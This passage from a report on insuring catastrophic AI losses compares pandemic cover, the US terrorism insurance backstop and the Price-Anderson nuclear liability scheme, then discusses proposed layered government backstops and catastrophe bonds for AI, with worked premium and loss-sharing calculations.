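The relief itself was probably the main reason the plans stalled. A government that has just given small firms $1.2 trillion cannot convincingly threaten to refuse them next time, so a restaurant owner has little reason to pay premiums for the same help. Governments also hesitate to guarantee a scheme when they would still need emergency spending on top of it, according to Schernberg. Without a scheme, taxpayers will probably still pay after the next pandemic, but nobody has agreed how much or collected premiums towards it.

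### The case for partial cover

A pandemic policy can be useful without covering every loss. In *Testimony of R.J. Lehmann to House Financial Services Subcommittee*, Lehmann argues that pandemic business interruption is not uninsurable in the way that arson by a building's owner is, because insurers had sold coverage for income lost to viruses. The $270 million college sports payment supports his argument. It replaced at most about a third of the lost revenue, since the men's basketball tournament alone would have brought in more than $800 million, but it arrived when the event produced no other income.

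A cap on each policy limits the insurer's total bill, but the claims would still arrive together. Suppose an insurer sells $100,000 of pandemic cover to thousands of restaurants, expects to pay every policy in full once in 35 years, and has to hold capital for the whole limit. With shareholders wanting 10% a year, as in the earlier example of correlated policies, and no expenses, each restaurant would pay:

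expected loss = $100,000 ÷ 35 ≈ $2,900 a year

charge for capital = 10% × ($100,000 − $2,900) ≈ $9,700 a year

premium ≈ $12,600 a year

That is more than four times the expected loss. A restaurant industry representative told GAO that many cash-strapped owners would decline even relatively affordable cover. As with AI cover, the price could be much lower if the insurer kept its pandemic business small relative to its hurricane and fire business, so private cover is most practical when few people have it.

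The British government tried a narrow version in September 2021, when it joined with insurers to offer up to £800 million of cover for live events that COVID-19 forced organisers to cancel. Schernberg sees room for a similarly limited, publicly backed scheme that would keep small firms going for perhaps three months. Insurers would mostly distribute the payments, carrying 0% to 5% of the risk at first and possibly 10% after two decades of building up capital. Even 5% of a $1.2 trillion loss is $60 billion. The industry could probably survive that, but it is roughly ten times what the market might commit to a new peril.

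Such a scheme could pay a fixed sum as soon as a public health authority declared an emergency and local officials closed businesses. The choice of trigger matters, and critics called the one in the World Bank's pandemic bonds too rigid. After an AI-assisted attack, a restaurant owner could collect the payment without having to prove, as a lawsuit would require, which model the attackers had used or what answers they had got from it. But the money would come from the restaurants' premiums and from taxpayers. The developer would pay nothing unless someone sued it successfully, so the scheme would give it no new reason to make its models safer.

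## Terrorism insurance after September 11

Insurers survived the pandemic largely because few of their policies covered firms' lost income. Standard commercial policies did cover the attacks of September 2001, and insurers paid the claims and then stopped selling terrorism cover. Since late 2002 they have sold it again with a US government backstop.

### Paying the claims and leaving the market

The September 11 attacks caused about $59 billion of insured losses in 2024 dollars, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) from the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office. Reinsurers bore about two-thirds of the loss, or $39 billion, and insurers bore the remaining amount, about $20 billion.

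Before the attacks, commercial policies generally did not exclude terrorism. Many insurers were therefore covering terrorism without having priced it separately, much as they now provide silent cover for AI. Reinsurers could withdraw quickly because many of their contracts came up for renewal on 1 January, less than four months after the attacks. An insurer that lost its reinsurance would have had to bear the next loss alone, so it had good reason to exclude terrorism too.

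Within days of the attacks, aviation insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they were cancelling cover for war and terrorism damage to people and property on the ground. Governments then provided cover so that planes could keep flying.

Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026) reports that the exclusions put construction projects on hold because lenders required terrorism insurance. Congress wrote that the shortage "could seriously hamper" construction, but this was a forecast and doesn't show how many projects were cancelled. The US economy was also in recession for much of 2001, so some projects would have stalled anyway. Still, banks had an obvious reason not to finance buildings that an uninsured attack could destroy.

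After September 11, insurers still had money, but they had lost confidence in their ability to estimate the next attack. An insurance lobbyist quoted in Hemenway (2026), *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*, says that terrorists, unlike storms, choose their targets.

### The federal backstop, step by step

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most lines of commercial property and casualty insurance, on terms that do not differ materially from the rest of the policy. Insurers can set their own price, and customers can usually decline the cover. In return, the Treasury pays part of the losses from a large attack and charges insurers nothing in advance.

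| Step | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Certification | The Treasury Secretary consults the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, then certifies the attack as terrorism |
| Programme trigger | Insured losses from certified attacks must reach $200 million in a calendar year |
| Insurer deductible | Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible lines |
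| Federal share | The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays 20% |
| Annual cap | Neither the Treasury nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for insured losses above $100 billion |
| Recoupment | The Treasury recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on commercial policies |

The certification requirement would exclude many AI disasters because it covers only acts by one or more individuals trying to coerce the population or influence the government. Terrorists who used an AI system to plan an attack could meet that test, but a faulty update to a popular model would not. Harm that an AI system caused on its own would be hard to fit into a definition written for people. The programme also excludes professional liability insurance, a likely source of claims over bad software.

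Congress originally authorised the programme for three years, to give private insurers time to start pricing the risk and build capacity. It has since renewed the programme four times, most recently until the end of 2027. Insurance Journal's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026) reports that the Senate agreed unanimously on 28 September 2026 to extend it to 2034. The House passed the extension on 8 December and sent it to President Trump to sign, according to Hemenway. The Senate's bill, as introduced, keeps the same sharing formula.

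### One attack through the formula

Suppose an attack causes $40 billion of insured losses, split equally among ten insurers that each collected $10 billion of eligible premiums in the previous year.

total deductibles = 10 × 20% × $10 billion = $20 billion

federal share = 80% × ($40 billion − $20 billion) = $16 billion

insurers' share = $20 billion + 20% × $20 billion = $24 billion

Whether the Treasury has to recover its $16 billion depends on a threshold based on the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over three years. The threshold is $58.7 billion for 2026. Since the whole $40 billion loss is below it, the Treasury must recover everything it paid plus 40%:

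surcharges = 140% × $16 billion = $22.4 billion

Eligible premiums came to $327 billion in 2025, so the surcharges would equal about 7% of one year's premiums. Firms that had declined terrorism cover would have to pay them too. For a loss of this size, the backstop is effectively an expensive loan. Insurers get $16 billion when they need it, and commercial policyholders pay back $22.4 billion later. This lets insurers pay for a disaster that happens before they have collected enough premiums, without leaving taxpayers to cover the cost.

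Taxpayers are more exposed to a larger attack. If the same ten insurers faced $100 billion of losses, they would pay $36 billion and the Treasury $64 billion. The Treasury would have to recover only the part that brings the industry's contribution up to the threshold:

mandatory recoupment, before the 40% addition = $58.7 billion − $36 billion = $22.7 billion

The Treasury could choose whether to recover the other $41.3 billion. Neither insurers nor the Treasury would pay for insured losses above the $100 billion cap, so policyholders would bear them. After a $150 billion insured loss, $50 billion in claims would go unpaid.

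The programme also does nothing about uninsured losses, which made up $90 billion of the $100 billion in damage in the earlier example of a failed AI model.

None of these steps has been tested in practice, because the Treasury has never certified an attack. The programme's record is therefore evidence of how insurers behave when they have a guarantee, but it offers little evidence of how well the programme would pay after an attack.

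### How much private cover has returned

Private reinsurers offered an estimated $4 billion to $6 billion of terrorism capacity in 2005 and $6 billion to $8 billion in 2014. By 2023, insurers reported reinsurance limits of $76.6 billion for a single terrorism loss, according to the Federal Insurance Office. Captives reported another $41.7 billion.

Reinsurance capacity grew, but by less than the difference between these figures, because the early ones estimate what reinsurers were willing to supply, while the later ones add up the limits that many separate insurers had bought. After an attack in Chicago, only insurers with policies there could claim on their reinsurance contracts, so the rest of the $76.6 billion would not be available to pay for the losses.

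Most of this reinsurance also depends on the backstop. In 2025, again excluding captives, 69% of it covered losses above the insurers' deductibles, where the Treasury pays $4 of every $5. The Reinsurance Association of America told the Treasury that its members' current participation was "contingent on the continued presence" of the programme.

Primary insurers now carry much more of the risk themselves. If an attack hit every insurer in proportion to its premiums, their combined deductibles would be:

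20% × $327 billion ≈ $65 billion

On that assumption, private insurers and their reinsurers would pay the $59 billion cost of a repeat of September 11 without any federal money. Losses from a real attack would be spread less evenly, so insurers with many policies in the targeted district would exceed their deductibles, while others would pay nothing.

Much less cover has returned for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. Insurers may exclude these losses from terrorism cover if their ordinary policies also exclude them, and many do so at least in part. The main exception is workers' compensation, which state law requires to cover employees' injuries from any kind of attack. Some states also require fire policies to cover fires whatever the cause.

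Reinsurance for these attacks is far scarcer than for conventional ones, and captives buy much of what is available for property. The broker Marsh says the cover is becoming easier to get, with several insurers selling separate policies, while an insurers' trade association calls reinsurance capacity "extremely limited". Both can be right, because a few new policies would noticeably change a tiny market. Terrorists who used AI to make a pathogen would therefore cause the kind of loss for which the least private capacity has returned in the 25 years since September 11.

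Britain had faced a similar withdrawal after IRA bombings in London. In 1993 insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer with a state guarantee. It collects premiums before an attack, whereas the US programme charges afterwards. Pool Re has since bought £2.85 billion of private reinsurance, including £100 million from catastrophe bonds. But it still has the guarantee after more than 30 years, so neither country's experience shows what private insurers would do without government support.

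### Does the backstop crowd out private cover?

The US programme provides reinsurance for free, which may be why private firms, unable to undercut it, sell so little. Schernberg sees crowding out in France too, where the state-backed reinsurer CCR provides most catastrophe reinsurance.

Congress has gradually reduced the federal role, which offers a partial test of whether the backstop crowds out private insurance. The original programme had no trigger, but Congress set one at $50 million for 2006 and raised it in stages to $200 million by 2020. Deductibles have grown with premiums, lifting the recoupment threshold from $48.5 billion in 2024 to $58.7 billion in 2026. The Federal Insurance Office observed no market disruption from these changes. Defenders of the programme can cite this as evidence that a backstop and a growing private market are compatible. Critics can reply that private insurers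 took on more risk once the government took on less, as one would expect if the backstop had been crowding them out.

The act also lapsed briefly in December 2014. Senator Crapo's office wrote in *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* that exclusions insurers had filed in advance took effect automatically, and terrorism cover became "effectively unavailable" across the country. The senator was promoting an extension, but the exclusions do show that insurers had planned to withdraw cover if the guarantee ended, though not what they would have sold a few years later, at higher prices and with no prospect of rescue.

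Most of the testimony in favour of the programme comes from groups that benefit from its free federal reinsurance. Insurers, brokers, reinsurers and policyholders' groups submitted most of the 18 responses to the Treasury's 2026 consultation. The association of state insurance regulators, which has less to gain, also doubted that private insurers would consistently offer meaningful capacity without help.

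Crowding out by the government's terrorism programme is a weak explanation for the shortage of cover against biological and chemical attacks. Lloyd's told the Treasury that insurers typically exclude biological and chemical losses whether or not terrorism caused them. The programme pays nothing for a chemical accident, so it can't be the reason insurers avoid covering one. Some crowding out is plausible for conventional attacks, because private firms have shown they can cover more of those losses. For the most extreme losses, private firms seem unwilling to sell much cover at any price customers would pay.

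Cheap cover could also make policyholders less careful. Schernberg finds that subsidised flood insurance in Britain and the United States hides the true risk and keeps people building in dangerous places. Terrorism cover is cheap too. Between 2003 and 2025, insurers other than captives earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums, only a little more than the insured loss from September 11. About 31% of US insurers add the cover to a broader policy at no extra charge, so a landlord with such a policy would not save on terrorism premiums by installing barriers.

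Insurers still have reason to be careful, since a large one can lose billions of dollars before the Treasury pays anything. It is harder to establish whether their customers take less care. Congress requires the Treasury to report on availability, price and several other matters, but not on how much policyholders spend on security. This concern would be stronger for AI, because a developer decides how thoroughly to test a model and when to release it, while a landlord has little influence over whether terrorists attack.

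### Asking insurers to price an AI disaster

Every year, as part of the terrorism programme, the Treasury also describes a hypothetical attack, and all but the small insurers estimate what they would pay. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

The 2026 scenario combined a physical attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, with a cyberattack that disrupted the cloud services they supported. Insurers estimated total losses of about $14.6 billion, nearly nine-tenths of which came from cyber policies. Insurers would pay $5.6 billion themselves, private reinsurers $4.1 billion and the Treasury $4.8 billion.

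An AI version could begin with a flawed update to a widely used model. Insurers would have to search their policies for silent cover and work out which clients depended on that model. In the earlier example, insurers' share of the damage could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. The insurers' answers could narrow that range considerably and would show whether the losses fell on many insurers or on a few that might fail.

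The estimates would be much less useful for setting a price. A scenario gives the cost if the disaster happens, but a premium also depends on how often it will happen. The Federal Insurance Office tried to estimate both for cyberattacks by running 10,000 simulations of self-spreading ransomware. Losses for the 61 insurers in its model were zero in a 1-in-50-year case, $3.3 billion in a 1-in-100-year case and $49 billion in a 1-in-1,000-year case. Those odds come from the model's assumptions, and modellers of AI disasters would have even less experience on which to base theirs.

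The AI exercise would have a serious gap if it copied the terrorism one and left out liability. The Treasury has excluded liability policies from its scenarios, except in 2020, because insurers cannot reasonably project who would sue whom after an attack. The omission is tolerable for terrorism, since liability made up 12% of the September 11 losses by one estimate. But lawsuits against the developer and its customers could be a large part of the claims after an AI disaster. The exercise would also miss uninsured damage and lost output, which would probably be most of the cost of a failed model.

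Better estimates might reduce cover at first, because an insurer that discovers a $5 billion exposure may exclude it. Estimating exposures would still be worthwhile, because it costs little and Congress could use the results to design a backstop before a disaster, instead of more than a year after one, as it did after September 11. The Treasury could probably include an AI-assisted terrorist attack in the federal terrorism insurance program under its existing powers. Covering an accidental AI failure, which has little to do with terrorism insurance, might require a new law.

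### A proposal for cyber reinsurance

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wants a second federal programme, for cyber losses. Its *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation* (2025) starts from the problem that clients everywhere depend on the same few suppliers, so neither insurers nor reinsurers can spread the risk. The same problem makes AI hard to insure.

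Under the proposal, the government would share insurers' losses above a set threshold, up to a cap, and recover its payments afterwards. FDD expects insurers to need less costly capital for each policy and therefore to sell more policies. In comments to the Treasury, FDD (2026) argued that the terrorism programme was not designed for cyber risk, and that terrorism probably accounts for only a fraction of what companies want to insure.

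FDD puts the cost to taxpayers at virtually nothing because the government would recoup its payments through surcharges. That is more doubtful for cyber than for terrorism. After an attack on one city, surcharges fall mostly on firms that the attack didn't affect. But if software that everyone uses failed, many of the firms paying the surcharges would have just lost money themselves, and the government might have to delay or forgive the surcharges.

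The programme would also cover only risks that most cyber policies already include. If insurers exclude failures of shared AI models, as some advisers recommend, federal reinsurance would not restore that cover unless Congress also required insurers to offer it, as it did for terrorism. FDD hoped Congress would create the programme when it renewed the terrorism act. The U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, extends the existing programme without adding one for cyber.

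## Nuclear liability and the layered backstop proposed for AI

Congress created the terrorism backstop after an attack, but it created the nuclear one in 1957, when the country had almost no commercial reactors and no insurer had ever paid for a serious accident at one. AI is at a similar stage, and both CSIS and the AIUC-led coalition report cite the nuclear scheme as a model. Under it, private insurers pay only the first $500 million of the damage an accident does to the public. The owners of all the country's large reactors share roughly the next $16 billion, and beyond that Congress has promised only to consider what to do.

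### What insurers would cover in 1957

Insurers faced four obstacles to covering reactors, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. The loss could be catastrophic, nobody could credibly predict it, there were very few reactors to spread it across, and they would bring in little premium.

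The shortage of premium is still easy to see. The average reactor site paid about $1.5 million for its liability cover in 2025, and the country had 56 sites in 2020:

56 × $1.5 million = $84 million a year

One accident that used up a site's full $500 million of cover would consume about six years of premiums from the entire industry.

Insurers responded by forming pools in which many companies each took a small share of the risk from every reactor. Together they could offer $60 million in cover, but utilities wanted much more. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), utilities largely refused to enter the market without affordable cover. U.S. *Senate Report 109-99* notes that Congress also wanted to ensure there would be money for the victims of an accident.

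The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of federal indemnity, a promise to pay claims above the private cover. It also capped total liability for one accident at the sum of the two:

$60 million + $500 million = $560 million

The insurers' pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, is the only one that writes nuclear liability cover in the United States. All ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so other insurers carry no silent cover for reactors, and a homeowner near a damaged reactor claims from the nuclear scheme instead of a home insurer. The AI exclusions that insurers filed in 2026 also remove AI risk from ordinary policies, but most leave the policyholder with nowhere else to claim.

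The pool has offered cover without interruption for more than 60 years, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers seem to price the nuclear risk they bear successfully. Although claims have rarely been large, private insurers now offer less cover for one site in real terms than they did at the start. The private layer rose from $60 million in 1957 to $450 million and then, on 1 January 2024, to $500 million, according to the American Nuclear Society. Consumer prices rose about elevenfold over the same period, so the original $60 million would be worth roughly $670 million today.

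That may partly reflect weak demand, since other funds now cover losses above the private layer and reactor owners have little need for more private cover. Still, it gives reason to doubt that AI insurance capacity will grow by itself once insurers have data. OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million is already more than half of what insurers offer a reactor site.

### The layers today

In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal indemnity with money from the industry. If the damage from an accident exceeds the private insurance, the owner of every large reactor has to pay a share of the excess, whoever caused the accident. These payments are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident. As more reactors opened, the industry's layer grew and the federal indemnity shrank. With the 80th large reactor, in November 1982, the private insurance and retrospective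 premiums together passed $560 million, and the federal indemnity for large reactors effectively ended. It remains for reactors under 100 megawatts and some other licensees.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts current private cover at $500 million per site. Above that, operators can owe about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, plus a further 5% if a court finds that claims may exceed both layers. One of the 95, at San Onofre in California, no longer operates but is still included.

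retrospective premiums = 95 × $158 million ≈ $15.0 billion

surcharge = 95 × $7.9 million ≈ $0.75 billion

total = $0.5 billion + $15.0 billion + $0.75 billion ≈ $16.3 billion

The liability cap stands at that total. Private insurers supply about 3% of it, and reactor owners supply the rest.

The owners' money would also arrive slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, or about $2.3 billion for all reactors. Collecting the $158 million per reactor would therefore take more than six years. The limit protects utilities from a sudden bill, but someone would have to lend the money to pay victims sooner.

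Above the cap, there is no fund or automatic federal payment, so a future Congress would have to vote for the money. Congress committed in 1975 to taking whatever action was needed to protect the public, and in 1988 it set the goal of "full and prompt compensation" and a procedure for drawing up compensation plans. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the law does not specify where the money would come from. Summaries that describe government as the third layer of the nuclear scheme are therefore out of date for large reactors.

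### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The worst accident at an American nuclear power station began on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. It had no detectable effect on anyone's health. Insurance adjusters were already paying evacuated families' living expenses by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. The insurers later reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses.

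The litigation lasted until 2003. The pool paid about $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that private insurers had $140 million available at the time of the accident, while Arceneaux and colleagues put the required layer for 1979 at $160 million. By either figure, the payments used about half of the private layer, and no other reactor owner paid anything.

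However, cleaning up the damaged reactor took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times as much as the liability claims. Price-Anderson covers harm to the public but not damage to the owner's site, so the NRC afterwards began requiring separate property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site.

In March 2011 an earthquake and a 45-foot tsunami wrecked reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at more than $200 billion. The table shows how today's American layers would apply to both accidents, treating the whole $200 billion as claims from the public.

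| Who pays | Three Mile Island, $71 million | Fukushima-scale accident, $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers, up to $500 million | $71 million | $0.5 billion |
| All reactor owners, retrospective premiums | Nothing | $15.0 billion |
| All reactor owners, 5% surcharge | Nothing | $0.75 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | Nothing | $183.7 billion |

In the larger accident, private insurers would pay 0.25% of the $200 billion in damage, and the whole scheme would pay about 8%. The scheme's share of public claims would be higher, because the $200 billion includes site cleanup, which the liability layers don't cover. If public claims made up only half the total, the scheme would pay 16% of them, leaving $84 billion unpaid.

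Arceneaux and colleagues expect the two layers to be enough for most accidents that engineers think plausible, and the United States has since required extra safety measures. The scheme's record supports only the bottom layer. From 1957 to 2018 the pool paid about $522 million over 243 alleged incidents, barely more than the cover for one site today, and no accident has reached the owners' layer. It is unknown whether the owners of 95 reactors would pay promptly or whether Congress would keep its promise.

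### Two designs for AI

The most detailed legal proposal is Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). It calls for a special regime for what Trout calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. As in nuclear law, a frontier developer's liability for these events would be strict, exclusive and capped. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, and they would sue the developer rather than every firm in the supply chain. Developers would have to carry insurance for this liability.

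Each feature is meant to make the risk easier to insure. Strict liability makes court decisions more predictable. Exclusive liability keeps an insurer from facing claims through the developer, the cloud provider and the customer for the same disaster, which lets it commit more capital to the developer. A legal duty to buy cover stops careful developers from opting out and leaving insurers with the reckless ones. Trout also argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger. A premium would replace an uncertain future cost with a certain one they have to pay now.

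The AIUC-led report by Trout and colleagues places this regime within a layered system in which private insurers and the industry would pay first and government would absorb the excess. They call a disaster costing more than about $50 billion a societal-scale risk, and think private markets can hardly insure one. They argue that government could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so developers already benefit from a free, unwritten guarantee. They therefore want government to commit in advance.

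A written guarantee lets the government ask for something in return, such as security measures, disclosure or contributions to a fund. The government could also share results from classified tests that no private insurer could obtain for itself, for example on how much a model helps someone trying to build a biological weapon. Trout and colleagues add that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net revenue, but the same is true of any guarantor that has collected fees and never had to pay a large claim.

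CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar layered backstop in stages. A national database of AI incidents would come first, then a map of the losses businesses cannot insure. Congress would use both to set the size of the layers. CSIS prefers the nuclear model to the terrorism one because federal money would cover losses beyond the industry's own capital instead of replacing that capital.

It attributes to the coalition report an AI version with about $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The report's chapter on catastrophes is less definite. It gives about $500 million and $13 billion as the layers of the nuclear scheme, marks its diagram of an AI tower as illustrative, and uses "low tens of billions" as its estimate of the catastrophe that would strain private markets. The AI figures are best read as adapted from the nuclear ones, and nobody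 has derived them from an estimate of AI losses.

They are still useful for a rough test. Suppose that the industry pool is $25 billion and that an AI disaster leads to $100 billion of valid claims:

government's share = $100 billion − $0.5 billion − $25 billion = $74.5 billion

Insurers would pay 0.5%, developers 25% and taxpayers nearly three-quarters. Insurers could easily cover their share, since the market might commit $5 billion to $7 billion to a new peril. The design depends much more on whether a few AI companies could pay their $25 billion share.

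Five AI developers sharing a $25 billion pool equally would owe $5 billion each, compared with $166 million per reactor under the nuclear scheme. Anthropic, with $131 billion in cash, could pay. But AI developers depend on investors, who might leave all five companies in the week after one of them caused a disaster. Reactor owners sell electricity, and demand for it hardly changes after an accident elsewhere. If one developer failed, the pool would lose a fifth of its money, whereas the nuclear scheme loses about 1% when a reactor leaves. Collecting some of the money in advance would reduce this danger.

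### Reactors and models

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory AI liability insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's. CSIS takes the proposal seriously but thinks the comparison has limits. About a hundred reactors operate at known sites under one regulator, and an accident at one damages the area around it. AI models, by contrast, run inside millions of business processes at tens of thousands of organisations that share no regulator.

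The contrast with nuclear power is weaker among AI developers. Three companies supply over 80% of deployments, so far fewer firms would have to pay into an AI pool than there are reactors. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress, described by CSIS, already defines large frontier developers as companies that build cutting-edge models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawmakers could identify the payers fairly easily, but tracing a particular loss to one of them is much harder.

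A second mismatch concerns whose losses the scheme would pay. Price-Anderson covers people with a legal claim for harm from a reactor. CSIS is worried about thousands of insured businesses losing money at once, and many of those businesses would have no claim against the developer worth making. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A firm that pays $50,000 a year for a model and loses $1 million when it fails could recover $50,000. If 100,000 such firms were hit:

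direct damage = 100,000 × $1 million = $100 billion

recoverable from the developer = 100,000 × $50,000 = $5 billion

An industry pool modelled on the nuclear one would pay $5 billion of a $100 billion disaster. To cover the rest, Congress would have to override the contracts with customers or reinsure the customers' own insurers, as it does for terrorism. The nuclear model fits better when the victims are not customers, for instance in an AI-assisted attack, because those victims never agreed to any contract terms.

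*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes that nuclear insurers worried from the outset about damage crossing borders. A treaty now provides extra money for nuclear accidents, but it adds only about $57 million to the American total. A popular AI model would fail in dozens of countries on the same day, so an American backstop would need a rule about foreign claimants.

### Deciding what counts as an AI catastrophe

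A release of radiation can be measured and traced to a reactor, but the definition of a "nuclear incident" is still among the legal issues that Arceneaux and colleagues review, and in 2021 they were still asking Congress to clarify when the act bars punitive damages. An AI statute would have to cover harm that is harder to measure and trace. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident" and how much cover should apply to incidents of different severity.

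CSIS would have the law specify in advance a category of foundation model failure, a threshold of total losses and an official to certify the event. Leung and colleagues likewise expect a trigger that combines certification with a threshold for insured losses. Trout suggests criteria that include the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as biological weapons) and whether critical infrastructure was hit.

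The word "failure" would be hard to apply. A model that gave terrorists accurate help with a pathogen would have caused harm without malfunctioning. If agents misclassified invoices at 10,000 firms for three months, lawyers could argue over whether that was one event or 10,000, and so over whether it passed the threshold. If each firm had adapted the model in its own way, the developer would blame the customers for the errors.

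CSIS cites Merck's case as a warning. The NotPetya malware, aimed at Ukraine in June 2017, also crippled the American drug maker's computers. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers. They refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike acts, and Western governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, finding in effect that wording meant for armed conflict did not apply to malware on a drug company's computers. The parties settled in January 2024, one day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

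The Merck dispute took six and a half years, and the state's highest court never ruled on what the disputed policy wording meant. Merck had the money to wait that long, unlike a restaurant or a small clinic. The facts were also fairly clear, since nobody doubted that NotPetya had done the damage. After an AI disaster, the parties might contest the cause as well as the wording.

Merck's dispute was over an exclusion in a private contract. A public scheme can avoid some disputes of this kind by letting an official decide whether an event qualifies. Under the terrorism act, courts cannot review the Treasury Secretary's decision on whether to certify an attack. This is quick, but it makes payment depend on a politician who may have reasons to hesitate.

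Congress could cover harm to third parties without defining AI failure. The pool could start paying once valid claims against a listed developer exceeded the private retention, whatever the model had done, much as the size of the claims triggers the nuclear layers. This would leave less to litigate, though victims would still have to prove that the developer's model caused their loss.

### The case against a backstop

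The liability cap is the oldest complaint about the nuclear scheme. A cap moves the cost of the worst accidents from reactor owners to victims or taxpayers, and owners pay nothing for the privilege. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1978, but a subsidy can be constitutional. Its size can be roughly estimated. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of core damage at 0.05 over ten years, apparently for all American reactors together. Assume that one such accident in ten would be as bad as Fukushima:

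uncovered loss = 0.5% a year × 10% × $183.7 billion ≈ $92 million a year

That is nearly $1 million per reactor, close to the $1.1 million that a site with one reactor pays for private cover. The one-in-ten assumption could easily be several times too high. The calculation is impossible for AI at present because nobody has a defensible figure for the probability.

Trout replies that liability is always limited in practice, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A cap set well above that amount, with compulsory insurance below it, would give victims more than a bankrupt developer would. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

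Trout's argument is sound for a small developer, but for a rich one it depends on the size of the cap. A cap of $16.3 billion, copied from the nuclear scheme, would shield about $115 billion of Anthropic's cash from victims' claims. A cap of $200 billion would meet his condition, but no private market would insure it, and most of the money would have to come from the industry or the state.

Critics also fear that developers would take less care. For harm to the public, a reactor owner pays at most the premium and about $166 million per reactor, whether the damage is $20 billion or $200 billion. The early scheme's federal fees did not correct this. Trout (2024) explains in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an owner could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant. Leung and colleagues give a government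 backstop the highest moral hazard rating of the six arrangements they compare, and say it would need deductibles, retentions and rules against free-riding.

Defenders can point out that the nuclear industry did not become careless. The private pool sends engineers to inspect reactors, and every owner has a stake in every other owner's safety. Those features could carry over to AI. But reactor owners also had reason to be careful because an accident can destroy their own plant. Three Mile Island's cleanup cost far more than its victims' claims. An AI developer's data centres would be undamaged if its model helped someone release a virus. The developer might lose its customers and its reputation, but if liability were its main reason for care, it would probably be less careful than reactor owners have been. An AI scheme would therefore need larger retentions than the nuclear one, and fees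 that depend on how a developer behaves.

The remaining objection is that it is too early to create a backstop. CSIS itself warns that without loss data Congress would be creating "a backstop authorized in the dark". Congress would commit public money without knowing how often or how much the scheme would pay, and the companies that benefited would lobby to keep it. Price-Anderson was supposed to help a young industry, and Congress has extended it to the end of 2065.

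CSIS answers that its backstop would be staged, and that it would never trigger or cost anything if the market develops as optimists expect. The claim that it would cost nothing goes too far, because a guarantee that never pays can still change how much risk developers take, and the public bears that risk in the meantime. A better reply is that Congress also had no loss data in 1957 and chose a backstop that could shrink. The federal indemnity for large reactors ended after 25 years because the industry's share rose as the industry grew. The liability cap was not designed to shrink and remains in place. Trout recommends expiry dates or a similar mechanism for AI.

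Waiting for data on ordinary incidents would help to set the private retention but not the layers above it. If Congress waited until after a disaster, it would be legislating in a crisis, as it did for terrorism. These are reasons to settle the definitions and the industry's contributions early and decide the size of the public layer last.

No legislature appears to have taken up an AI backstop by early December 2026. The bills that CSIS reviews, in Congress and in states including California, Connecticut and Ohio, concern audits, incident reports and licensed verifiers. CSIS says Congress should begin preparing a backstop. In June, Leung and colleagues ranked six arrangements by how soon they were likely to appear and put a government backstop last, because no AI disaster had yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one.

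## Catastrophe bonds for AI disasters

Investors worldwide hold shares and bonds worth well over $200 trillion, more than a hundred times the roughly $2 trillion of capital that insurers and reinsurers hold. Catastrophe bonds let some of those investors take on disaster risk directly. In January 2026 the online magazine AI Frontiers published a proposal for AI developers to sponsor such bonds, starting with $350 million to $500 million of cover.

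### A cyber bond, step by step

The closest existing product is a catastrophe bond that covers cyberattacks and outages. In December 2025 the insurer Beazley used one to obtain $300 million of reinsurance from investors. *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025), an entry in the deal directory of the trade news site Artemis, lists the terms.

Beazley is the sponsor, the party buying protection. PoleStar Re, a special-purpose company in Bermuda, sold the bonds and holds the investors' money as collateral, so the full amount is available before any disaster happens. Beazley pays PoleStar Re a premium, known as the spread, for three years of reinsurance. Investors receive a coupon made up of that spread plus the interest on the collateral.

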